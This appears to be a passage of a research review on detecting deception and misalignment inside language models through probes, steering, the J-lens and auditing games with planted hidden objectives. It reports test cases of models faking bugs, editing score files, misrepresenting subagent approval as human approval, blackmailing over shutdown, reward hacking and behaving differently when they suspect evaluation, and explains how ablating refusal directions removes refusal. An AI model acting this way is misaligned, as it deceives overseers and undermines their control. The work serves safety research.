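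The auditor may not need a probe for these cases. The researchers also asked each model whether it had responded truthfully, and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. This simple measure had a median AUROC of 0.913 across the eight models, compared with 0.908 for the most complex probe. The probes had a clearer advantage in monitoring agents instructed to carry out a hidden side task. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe on Qwen3.5 397B outperformed a language model that read the actions but not the reasoning, flagging 25 to 28 percentage points more of the actions taken after the side task had begun.

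### One concept or a family?

The generic probe's results on MASK and sandbagging suggest that models don't represent all deception in the same way. If they did, a probe trained on one kind should find the others. But models also seem to have fewer directions for deception than we have names for its types. When Natarajan and colleagues compared their 16 specialised probes, those for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies gave very similar scores, with an average correlation of 0.85. A group that included bluffing, concealment and overt lies had a correlation of 0.53, and the probe for counterfeiting matched none of the others.

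Some of the apparent variety may also come from limited training data. The generic probe was trained on about 200 facts and a single pair of instructions. The FIBS probes were trained on a much wider range of lies and transferred to hidden goals, sabotage by agents, and false answers by Chinese models about politically sensitive topics. Performance on one of the sabotage tests was still improving when the researchers had used all their data. On that test, combinations of linear probes usually did nearly as well as more complex probes on large models, so the variety of examples probably mattered more than the complexity of the probe.

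The probes that transfer so well, though, detect known falsehoods. FIBS leaves out statements that are true but misleading, and its probes don't aim to detect intent. An agent could deceive its user without saying anything false by reporting the half of a task it finished and omitting the half it abandoned. These studies therefore suggest that deception is a family of related behaviours, in which many lies share a signal for saying something the model represents as false, while secrecy, role-play and misleading omission have their own signals. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda likewise expect the simpler kinds of deception to have separate mechanisms.

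There is much less evidence on whether probes can detect strategic intent. A probe could respond to every known falsehood and still not distinguish a model that lies on instruction from one that lies to protect its own goal. Researchers would need confirmed examples of lies told to protect a model's own goal to find out whether they have a signal that instructed lies lack.

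## What do other dangerous behaviours look like inside a model?

Researchers have found simple ways to control some broad, character-like behaviours, while narrow skills such as addition remain only partly explained. A varied behaviour may therefore not need an explanation with many parts. Malice, for example, seems more varied than lying, which always involves saying something false. A malicious model might suggest a bank robbery to one user and tell another never to see a doctor.

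Researchers can control a behaviour without being able to explain it. A feature is sufficient for a behaviour if strengthening the feature in an ordinary model produces the behaviour. It is necessary if a model that shows the behaviour stops doing so when the feature is removed. If researchers know only that the feature is more active when the behaviour occurs, they have found a correlation, which may be enough for an alarm but doesn't show that the feature causes the behaviour.

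The method of removal matters too. Ablation subtracts exactly as much of a direction $r$ (of length 1) as the activation contains:

$$x' = x - (x \cdot r)\,r$$

Negative steering subtracts a fixed amount of the direction, $\alpha r$. If the direction is present at strength 2 and $\alpha$ is 5, ablation leaves 0 while negative steering leaves −3, which may push the model towards the opposite behaviour. Success with negative steering is therefore weaker evidence than success with ablation that the direction was necessary.

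### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further on a small dataset) to write insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect after training on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice first suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

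Wang and colleagues looked for the cause with an SAE of 2.1 million features, trained on GPT-4o's middle layer. Using 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, they compared each feature's average activity before and after the bad training and kept the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most. They steered the original GPT-4o with each one. Ten stood out for producing misaligned answers while keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less. Subtracting these features from the badly trained models reduced their misalignment.

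The strongest of the ten, which the researchers called the "toxic persona" feature, is active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a persona. Several others concern sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice. These features may explain why narrow training has such broad effects. A model learns many characters from its original training text, and a character who gives bad advice about cars probably behaves badly in other ways. Strengthening that character may be easier than learning to give bad advice only about cars. Some reasoning models that the team had rewarded for bad answers mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their chains of thought.

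The breadth of the behaviour is then a reason to expect a simple cause, because something has to connect car advice with bank robbery. Work without SAEs is consistent with this. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that training on different kinds of bad advice leads to similar directions in activation space.

However, none of the badly trained models had a mix of misbehaviour that matched any one feature. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate about facts, whereas a feature for satire did reduce its accuracy.

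Vetter and colleagues repeated the search in four open models. Training on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice made 17–35% of the models' answers to eight open-ended questions misaligned. The researchers then chose 126 features, mainly by their labels, and used them to steer well-behaved versions of the models. Twenty-five of the features produced coherent misalignment. The strongest, a "harmful jailbreak persona" in Gemma 3 27B, made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after the harmful training. In the three other models, features drawn at random from the same pool almost never had this effect. The labels were therefore useful here, unlike the "deception" labels in the Secret Hitler experiment, although four out of five of the chosen features did not produce coherent misalignment.

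Suppression worked well in places. Subtracting a feature for megalomaniacal declarations cut misalignment in Gemma 2 9B to about 1%, whichever kind of bad advice had caused it. But the features that best induced misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not reliably remove it, so a feature can be sufficient without being necessary. Strengthening features that bad training had weakened was about as effective as subtracting harmful ones. For models trained on bad medical advice, the misalignment rates were:

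| Model | Feature strengthened | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Assistant role-claims | 22.9% | 1.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Safety consent warning | 20.7% | 2.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Polite uncertainty markers | 27.5% | 1.25% |

A lack of polite uncertainty is an unlikely explanation for why Gemma turned malicious. These interventions usefully show that a single direction can override the behaviour, but they don't identify its cause. They also left the rate of incoherent answers unchanged, and models trained on bad security advice were harder to repair.

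Ordinary retraining can repair a model too. Wang and colleagues retrained a version of GPT-4o that had been trained on insecure code, using 35 steps of four good examples each. Secure code reduced misalignment to 0.1%, and correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. But the model retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code, so the retraining had removed more of the broad misalignment than of the narrow habit that caused it.

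The toxic persona feature may also be useful as a warning. Its activity rose substantially when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the misalignment tests still measured 0% misalignment. Those tests eventually detected misalignment as the share of bad data increased.

### Refusal

Refusal is another broad disposition, since a model may refuse requests about anything from explosives to tax fraud. It is a safeguard, so losing it is dangerous. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found a refusal direction in many chat models by averaging activations over harmful requests and subtracting the average over harmless ones. Ablating this direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The direction was thus both necessary and sufficient for refusal, a stronger result than for any of the persona features.

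In 2025, Wollschläger and colleagues searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They found several that control refusal and are largely independent, in the sense that removing one has little effect on the others. If each is needed for refusal, removing any one of them is enough to stop it, whereas removing a single direction would have done little if they were backups for one another. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, also found SAE features that affect refusal in two open chat models.

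A safety team that monitors only the 2024 direction could therefore miss an attack that works through another.

### Withheld answers

A model sometimes gives a wrong answer instead of openly refusing. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for November 2025, Goel and colleagues studied this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 129 two-option multiple-choice questions. The model answered all of them correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when a sentence before the question suggested that the user would do something harmful with the answer.

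The model still seemed to represent which option was right, since a feature for correct answers was more active on the correct option in about 93% of cases. The failure came later, in attention heads that normally carry the correct option forward. In these heads, a "refuse and redirect" feature at the current token combined with features for harmful phrases at earlier tokens to reduce attention to those phrases. The two options then received similar attention, and the model often chose the wrong one.

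Negative steering on the refuse-and-redirect feature restored accuracy to 93%. Steering only the inputs of certain middle-layer heads worked equally well, which supports the proposed mechanism. The researchers didn't add the feature to neutral questions, so the feature alone may not be enough to make the model withhold an answer.

This behaviour looks closer to a reflex than to strategic deception, although the model has information about the right answer and gives the wrong one. A model that was deliberately misleading its user could pick the wrong option every time, whereas 48.1% is about what guessing would give. That total doesn't rule out reliable withholding on half of the questions. However, the refuse-and-redirect feature had no notable interaction with the features for correct answers, and it steered attention away from harmful-sounding text.

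Harm detection was harder to isolate. Suppressing the harm feature on the correct option did not reliably restore accuracy, although strengthening it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. Goel and colleagues suggest that the model may assess harm over many layers before the result reaches the refusal feature. The SAE-like dictionary also left an unexplained remainder, and they had not worked out how it interacted with the refusal feature.

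### Reward hacking

Models trained with rewards for completing tasks can learn to earn the reward without doing what the developer wanted, for example by exploiting a bug in the grading program. This is called reward hacking. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) presents probes for detecting it. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in showing that such probes work.

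The company ran three strong open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three benchmarks for agents and found reward hacking in 50–96% of runs. Examples include copying a memorised solution despite instructions to solve the problem, and reasoning about hidden tests. To find an internal signal, the researchers took the difference between average activations on simple made-up coding examples. They then checked which internet texts activated the resulting direction most strongly. One described computer makers who design machines to do well on speed tests, and another described an image-processing model that cheated by hiding information in its output.

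Goodfire reports that its probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch cases that a language model misses when it reads the chain of thought. The texts make it more plausible that the direction represents cheating rather than an incidental feature of the coding examples. But a direction can represent cheating as a topic without causing the model to cheat, so this evidence shows only a correlation.

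For monitoring, a correlation may be enough, particularly when the behaviour is this common. The AgentDecept probe's alarms would nearly all be false if deception were rare. But if half of all runs contained the behaviour, a detector with the same recall and false-positive rate would be right in

$$\frac{0.568 \times 0.5}{0.568 \times 0.5 + 0.02 \times 0.5} \approx 97\%$$

of its alarms.

Other findings suggest that models represent their own misconduct. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 says that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Interpretability analyses indicated that the model internally represented these actions as transgressive while taking them. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature, which was found through a different kind of misbehaviour, was more active in a model trained to cheat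 on coding problems, even though that model scored 0% on their main test of misalignment. On other tests, such models were more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, so the feature gave some warning of this behaviour.

### Evaluation awareness

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. This is not harmful in itself, but test results would be misleading if the model behaved well only in tests. Researchers can look for evaluation awareness by comparing the model's activations on test-like prompts with those on prompts that resemble real use, or by choosing SAE features related to testing. They can then steer against the resulting directions to see how the model behaves when it no longer treats the situation as a test.

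Steering against directions for evaluation awareness made misaligned behaviour more common in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In another Claude model, it reduced remarks about being tested but hardly changed the rate of misalignment. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on work at Apollo Research, Hobbhahn (2025) reported that removing evaluation awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and inserting it reduced such behaviour. Anthropic also steered Mythos 5 against a related state, awareness of being graded, and this changed how the model communicated in coding tasks.

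A model's belief about the purpose of a test may affect its behaviour more than its suspicion that it is being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared the behaviour of six OpenAI models in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, whereas models that behave well only under observation would be expected to do better. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's correct purpose shifted its success rate substantially, and telling it a false purpose shifted the rate substantially in the opposite direction.

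A small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2 is consistent with this. In peralice (2026), *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the model cheated on a trap task 34% of the time, but only 7% of the time when an added line stated that the environment measured agent behaviour. The same line reduced cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The line revealed both that the task was a test and what it measured. The post describes its results as tentative.

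Newer models also seem to consider very often whether they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, and the model considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of the runs of one test, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results. The institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. One of these properties is the need to write out reasoning. Without written working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model tested. As models need to write less down, auditors will depend more on internal signs of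 evaluation awareness.

Anthropic already uses such signs. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores how much the model's awareness of being tested affected its behaviour. The judge linked this awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company says little about whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much. The judge's score can't settle this, because it rates a link that the investigator inferred and doesn't compare behaviour with and without the awareness.

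During a cyber test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, with invalid justifications. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. An auditor who found a strong "this is a simulation" signal during the attack might therefore have found the model's excuse for attacking rather than what caused it to attack.

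### Are these the easy cases?

The evidence for these signatures varies a good deal:

| Behaviour | Sufficient? | Necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | Yes, for some features in every model tested | Unclear; negative steering often works, but so does strengthening unrelated good traits |
| Refusal | Yes | Yes for the 2024 direction, though it is not the only one |
| Withheld answers | Not tested | Probably, for most of the questions |
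| Reward hacking | Correlated only | Correlated only |
| Evaluation awareness | Some evidence that inserting it improves behaviour | Depends on the model |

A list like this probably overstates how often dangerous behaviours have simple mechanisms, because researchers are more likely to publish a clean result than a messy one. Suppose that one behaviour in five has a clean mechanism, and that researchers publish 80% of the clean results and 10% of the messy ones. Clean mechanisms would then make up two thirds of the published cases:

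$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.1} \approx 0.67$$

These rates are invented, and the bias is surely weaker for some behaviours than for others. Researchers studied emergent misalignment because it was surprising and refusal because it was important, before anyone knew whether either had a simple mechanism. They also publish some failures, such as the probes' poor results on the model that deliberately does badly at mathematics.

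Selection also happens within a study. Wang and colleagues went from 2.1 million features to ten by keeping those that best controlled misalignment, so we should expect the ten to control it well. Vetter and colleagues tested random features, a useful check which shows that steering with an arbitrary feature doesn't produce the same effect.

Wang and colleagues call their case "a relatively straightforward auditing scenario". They already knew what the misbehaviour was, had prompts that reliably produced it, and could compare the model before and after a short period of narrow training. The features responsible were therefore likely to be among the most prominent changes. Researchers would have none of these advantages with a trait that emerged gradually over a model's whole training.

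They did remove one advantage by ranking features on the fine-tuning data alone, without the prompts that elicit misalignment. The toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 features that changed most, so an auditor reading the list might have noticed them. But to confirm that those features caused the misbehaviour, the auditor would still have needed to know what misbehaviour to test for.

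## Is strategic deception likely to be a hard case?

There are still too few confirmed examples of strategic deception to measure how well current methods would explain it. But we can ask what a model would need in order to deceive strategically, and whether that would make its behaviour easier or harder to explain.

One argument suggests that it should be among the easier cases:

1. To deceive a particular audience, a model has to work out what that audience believes and how it will react, which takes several steps of reasoning.
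2. Models carry out this kind of reasoning in J-space, the part of their activity tied to words they could say.
3. Auditors can read J-space.

If all three premises are true, a planned lie should be easier to find than a routine skill like breaking lines at the right width.

### Does deception require reasoning about an audience?

The first premise is close to true by definition. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* (Eleni Angelou and Lewis Smith, 2025) describes strategic deception as behaviour that depends on beliefs about what others think and how they will respond, so trained reflexes don't count.

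But a definition can't show how much harmful deception meets it. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) gives a little evidence. Eighteen models played customer service agents. Before each conversation, the model had to say correctly what the company owed the customer, so a later false denial was unlikely to be a mistake. Its private instructions then gave it a business reason to refuse, without telling it to lie.

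On average, the models lied in about a quarter of these cases, whether the simulated customer started out trusting or suspicious. But among the eleven models that lied fairly often, lies succeeded 58% of the time with the most trusting customers and 18% with the least trusting. A model that planned its lies around the audience would presumably lie more to customers who were easy to fool, so the steady rate suggests habit somewhat more than planning. This is weak evidence, because the models could only infer a customer's trust level from the replies.

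### Does that reasoning run through J-space?

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes two experiments that come closer to planning than the one in which swapping "spider" for "ant" in J-space changed a model's answer about legs. In one, Sonnet 4.5 followed the line "The soldier marched into the night" with a line ending in "the coming fight". The J-lens showed "fight" before the model began that line. When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the ending became "the morning light", so the planned rhyme had also influenced the word before it.

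In the other, the prompt said that the model had last chosen A and that the outcome had made it happy or sad, then asked it to choose again between A and B. The J-lens lists contained words like "repeat" after a happy outcome and "switch" after a sad one. Swapping these words reversed the choice in both directions. The model had apparently chosen a strategy and followed it without writing it down.

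Other swaps worked less reliably. When Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues swapped countries, months, animals and number words across sixteen kinds of question, the model gave the expected new answer in 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in J-space before the swap. The model may have represented those concepts elsewhere, or in a form that doesn't correspond to any single token.

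None of these swaps changed what the model thought another person believed, and this premise needs a test that does. Such a test would also be difficult to run with the J-lens. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that its lists show which concepts are present but not how they fit together. A planned lie depends on who is unaware of what, and we could not work that out from a list containing "auditor", "logs" and "unaware".

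### What the J-lens showed in audits

The best evidence that auditors can read a model's unspoken reasoning comes from transcripts of Anthropic's own safety tests. In four of them, Claude Opus 4.6 did something dishonest or at least concealed:

| What the model did | Words in the J-lens lists |
|---|---|
| Planted an invented bug in a codebase after failing to find a real one | "panic" as it changed course, then "fake" at the verb "add" |
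| Edited the file that held its performance score instead of improving the system | "manipulation" and "realistic" |
| Replaced a tool's wrong result with the right one and didn't mention it | "hiding" and "secret" |
| Had a subagent approve its action, then passed this off as human approval | "fake", "fraud" and "unsafe" |

In the first case, "fake" appeared before the model had written any word related to deception, so the J-lens gave information that the model's text did not. The third case is less clear because "hiding" appeared before the tool had returned its wrong result, and Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues attribute the word to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private. A suspicious word may therefore reflect the situation rather than the model's purpose.

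A blackmail test shows the same problem. Sonnet 4.5 had access to a company's email and learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that day. The J-lens lists contained "leverage" and "scandal" while the model read the emails about the affair, and "leverage", "threatening" and "murder" just before it replied. The word "leverage" may show only that the model had noticed an opportunity for blackmail. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 ordinary runs, so an alarm triggered by that word would have flagged a model that was not going to blackmail anyone.

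The lists also contained "fake" and "fictional". After the researchers removed the directions for these and similar words, the model called the situation a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. In most of the other runs, it still refused on ethical grounds. Nanda points out that the intervention may partly have stopped the model from writing words like "test", which would change its later reasoning regardless of what it had represented internally.

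The J-lens also revealed words related to deception in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and become more broadly malicious. When a user asked this model for a function to check credit card numbers, with no test to cheat on, the lists at the start of the reply contained "fake", "secretly", "fraud" and "trick". A comparison model showed almost no such words across 40 ordinary coding prompts. A different test model, trained to exploit the biases of the systems that grade it, had "reward" and "bias" in its lists even when asked for 17 times 23.

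These words were present when the models had nobody to deceive, so they don't reveal a plan to mislead a particular audience. They might reflect a standing disposition, or just a topic that training had made prominent. The cheating model showed a substantial signal after training on documents about cheating, before it was rewarded for cheating. Nanda suspects such training can make a model think about the topic all the time, and expects many false positives if auditors use the J-lens to monitor for hidden deception. But Nanda was very impressed by "reward" and "bias" as clues for starting an investigation.

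Even a good clue may be too vague to settle a case. In another test, Opus 4.6 saw a reward function that rewarded even numbers, and when a user then asked it for a random odd number, it answered 42. An automated auditor assessed three claims about what the model had represented while doing this. It scored 4.5 out of 10 with the J-lens and 10 out of 10 with an NLA, but the comparison favoured the NLA because the researchers had taken the correct answers from earlier work with NLAs.

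### Does J-space carry the dishonesty or the honesty?

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues also tested whether J-space affects honesty. They trained Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when interrupted and asked for them. They then placed it in transcripts where an agent had invented a software bug, and asked it for a progress summary without asking for any reflection. On a scale where 1 means presenting the invented bug as real, the average score fell from 0.25 before training to 0.07 afterwards. Removing 176 J-lens directions for words such as "ethical" and "truth" raised the trained model's score to 0.22 and left the untrained model's at 0.25.

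Words in J-space therefore accounted for most of the improvement in honesty. The untrained model's dishonest summaries did not depend on those words, but they may have depended on other words that the researchers left in place.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception* includes a small pilot that looks for signs of the truth inside a model that is lying. The researchers applied the J-lens to Qwen3.5 27B and Llama 3.1 8B in 16 single-reply scenarios about whether a customer was entitled to something, and compared the scores for "yes" and "no". When Qwen read the question, the difference between the two scores distinguished customers who were entitled from those who weren't, even if Qwen had been instructed to deny the claim. By the first word of a deceptive answer, the difference had shifted towards "no" in both models. This is unsurprising, because the J-lens reads out words that a model is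 disposed to write, and the model was about to deny the claim. The researchers caution that the score difference doesn't measure belief or intent.

### Five ways deception could be hard to read

The opposing argument has a different structure. Any one of these premises would be enough to make some deception hard to read:

1. Deception is a relation between what a model believes, what it says and what it wants someone else to believe, so no single part need carry it.
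2. A deceptive policy that training rewards may become a routine that needs no deliberation.
3. The goal behind the deception may be tacit.
4. Omission and self-serving reasoning can mislead people without any thought of deceiving them.
5. The plan may be spread over many steps or agents.

Deception might be an arrangement of parts that each have an innocent use. Angelou and Smith illustrate this with an example from Gilbert Ryle, in which a visitor to Oxford sees the colleges, libraries and offices, then asks where the university is. The university is the way these parts are organised. In *Deep Deceptiveness*, Nate Soares imagines an AI that plans to send a laboratory a long set of instructions. It compares the plan with past cases and finds that the human-operated laboratory has been slower to start work when outputs were unusually long. If the delay comes from people checking the instructions,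 a plan to shorten the delay could weaken their oversight, even though every step of the reasoning looks like ordinary engineering.

The story shows how this could happen, but it is fiction. Soares claims more generally in *Truth and Advantage* that it is hard to stop an AI from using advantageous facts it knows, but this claim rests on an analogy offered "without much defense".

A behaviour that depends on a relation can also have its own part in the model. Refusal, for example, depends on how a request relates to a model's rules, yet many chat models have a direction that controls it. In a comment on the deception detector post, one of its authors accepts that other mental states may have equally simple counterparts in the model, but objects to assuming that all of them do. If deception has no such counterpart, auditors could still look for its components, such as a model of what the user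 believes. Angelou and Smith suggest training classifiers on these components because they occur much more often than scheming does. However, the classifiers' errors would add up. If three of them each caught 90% of cases and their misses were independent, all three would fire in only about 73% of cases.

The claim about routines is also a conjecture, though Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues take it seriously because well-practised skills do bypass J-space. The only direct evidence is against it and comes from a single model, the one that learned to cheat on coding tasks. Rewarding the cheating made words like "secretly" more common in the J-lens lists, and later safety training made them less common. Longer training might have had a different effect. Training a model against a detector can also make the detector unreliable, since the model may lose the signal but keep the behaviour.

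Tacit goals are possible in principle, as Dennett's chess program shows, but nobody has demonstrated one behind a language model's deception. Angelou and Smith consider the possibility important and aren't sure what research could address it. However, a tacit goal would not hide everything, because a model that adjusts its lies to each listener needs information about the listener somewhere in its activations, even if it doesn't explicitly represent the goal anywhere.

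There is evidence that models mislead people by omission. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception*, 88% of the lies about security deposits and 86% of those about vehicle recalls involved omission. But the study counted a case as a lie only if it also contained a false claim, so we can learn little from these figures about omission on its own.

In one of Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.5 searched for news about interpretability research and received fabricated results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model left these results out of its answer and reported progress it had made up. The J-lens lists contained "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that the model had recognised an attempt to manipulate it. An auditor could learn from these words why the model ignored the results, but the words don't show that it was thinking about misleading the user.

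Models can also reason in self-serving ways. Claude Mythos 5, for example, used invalid arguments to conclude that the real people it was attacking were simulated. A model that convinces itself this way may then make false statements that it internally represents as true, so a lie detector would find no sign of lying.

Several agents could each carry out part of a deceptive plan. One agent could record only the tests that pass, a second could summarise the record accurately, and a third could send the summary to an auditor. An auditor who examined only the second or third agent would find no lie. But if some agent designed this arrangement to mislead the auditor, examining the step where it did so might reveal the plan. If no agent designed it, the result is misleading but not strategic. The audits above each cover a single model's transcript, so they don't test for deception spread over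 several agents.

### Reasoning that a model doesn't write down

Newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, as GPT-6 Astra's results in mathematics showed. An auditor who reads only a model's text could therefore miss the steps behind a lie.

The model's activations may still be readable. The J-lens was designed to show steps the model doesn't write down, and removing J-space harmed the model's mathematics much less when it could write out its working. This suggests that some unwritten reasoning takes place in J-space, where auditors might be able to read it. For this reason, Nanda considers such tools a useful complement and backup to reading the chain of thought.

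The outlook may be worse for models trained to reason in long sequences of activations instead of text. Nanda worries that enough of this training could make their representations drift away from directions that correspond to words. That is a conjecture about future models, and the results for GPT-6 Astra are not evidence for it.

### A planned lie and a habit of overstating success

The two arguments mostly concern different behaviours, though both can produce the same false statement. Suppose a coding agent passes seven of ten tests but tells an auditor that it passed all ten. In one version, the agent has learned that the auditor will read its summary but won't rerun the tests, and it lies to keep its access to the codebase. In the other, human graders gave confident reports higher scores during training, and the agent now reports complete success at the end of most tasks.

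If the first argument is right about planned lies, the available methods should give different results:

| Method | Planned lie | Habit of overstating success |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the agent that the auditor will rerun the tests | It admits the failures or changes its story | It usually makes the same claim |
| Read its written reasoning | It may mention the auditor, unless it plans silently | It doesn't mention the auditor |
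| Apply the J-lens just before the report | Words about checking or hiding, and perhaps "failed" | Words about finishing or success |
| Use a probe for known falsehoods | An alarm | An alarm only if the agent still represents the failures as it writes |
| Remove J-space | The lie no longer fits what the auditor knows | The overstatement survives |
| Ask why it made the claim | A second lie, which the probe may also catch | A correction, or an explanation it represents as true |

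Nobody has run this comparison, and some of the results would be hard to interpret. For example, removing J-space could disrupt the planned lie just by making the agent worse at writing reports, so researchers would have to check that it could still write an accurate one. The last row follows a proposal by workshop participants, reported in *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop*, to apply lie detectors to a model's answers about its motives instead of to the original suspicious behaviour.

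Changing what the agent believes about the auditor is probably the most informative test, because it doesn't depend on finding the right part of the model. But a habit can also respond to a phrase such as "will rerun the tests" if training has linked that phrase to honest reports. Researchers should therefore vary what they tell the agent about the auditor, for instance that the auditor has already seen the three failures or can't open the test files. Unlike a habit, a planned lie should change with what each statement implies even when the wording is unfamiliar.

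A habit of overstating success would also do harm, but ordinary testing can find it. The agent would overstate its success whether or not it expected a check, so developers could compare its reports with the test results and correct the habit in training. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda make the same point about flattery, and focus on strategic deception because a strategic model might behave well during such tests.

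The hardest case would be a model that adapts its lies to each auditor but has practised this so often that it can do it without J-space. Researchers could look for this by saving copies of a test model throughout training and running the comparison on each copy. If words about the auditor disappeared from the J-lens lists while the lies still matched what the auditor knew, that would be the first direct evidence that strategic deception can become automatic.

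## How often do auditors find behaviours planted on purpose?

Nobody has a complete list of a commercial model's unwanted behaviours, so the share that an audit finds is unknown. Researchers can measure this share only in models they have altered themselves. One team trains a hidden behaviour into a model, another looks for it without knowing what it is, and the first team then checks the answer. Researchers call this exercise an auditing game and the altered model a model organism.

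Results range from auditors classifying every model correctly to getting four out of five wrong. Much of the difference seems to come from how the behaviour was planted and whether the auditor can find traces of the data used to plant it.

### The hidden-objective game

Anthropic ran the best-known auditing game in 2025. The target was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a secret aim of getting high scores from its reward model, a second model that imitates human raters and supplies the scores used in training. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Anthropic first trained the target on made-up documents about a University of Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as higher scores for recipes with chocolate, and others were not, such as lower scores for advice to see a doctor. Anthropic then trained the target to act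 on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

The other five preferences help show whether the model has an aim or just 47 separate habits. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the procedure on Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, also holding back five preferences. Their model came to act on those five more often too, although it had only read about them.

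Three of the four human teams that investigated the original model found its hidden aim, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench*. Later work suggests that access to the training data was crucial. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Bricken, Wang and colleagues replaced the human teams with a language model that could chat with the target model, analyse data and use interpretability tools. It found the hidden aim in 13% of runs and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Running many copies of it in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%.

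These automated investigators could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the target, but failed when the SAE's training data left out the Oxford documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore worry that the SAE was mainly a complicated way to search for incriminating documents.

SAEs did slightly better in the Llama replication. Sheshadri and Gupta's team used an SAE that had never been trained on the planted documents, and found a feature that was active when the model added needless decimal places, recommended films or quoted a country's population. The feature was also active on the documents about the Oxford study. But it responded to chemistry and other technical text too, and the researchers, who already knew what had been planted, were unsure whether it would have helped an auditor.

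### Finding the aim without the training data

In a real audit, the training data responsible for a behaviour might be extremely rare, or no specific data might be responsible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether NLAs, which turn activations into text, could help in such cases. They trained an NLA and an SAE on generic text and gave them to an automated investigator in various combinations. With an NLA but no training data, the investigator found the planted aim 12–15% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Without an NLA, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. These figures aren't comparable with the earlier 13%, because the investigator was a different model with different software.

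In a typical success, the investigator got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, applied the NLA across the answer, and read in its output that the chocolate was an example of "known reward model biases". The SAE showed features for individual habits, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the aim that connected them.

The result depends on the grading rules and the layer the researchers chose. They extended the rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, though they checked the grader against their own judgements of 22 reports. An NLA trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model often named specific preferences but never mentioned reward models.

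When investigators could search the collection that contained the Oxford documents, searching alone worked well and the NLA added nothing. They did worse when they could also search the data from the later training stages, because they expected the cause to be there and looked there first.

The success without training data may also be partly due to how Anthropic planted the aim. An NLA starts as a copy of its target, so this one began with some knowledge of the Oxford study. An NLA in a real audit would also begin with its target's knowledge. But this target had been trained on documents that described its aim in plain words. A model that learned to get high scores from its reward model through ordinary training might have no such description for an NLA to reveal.

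### AuditBench

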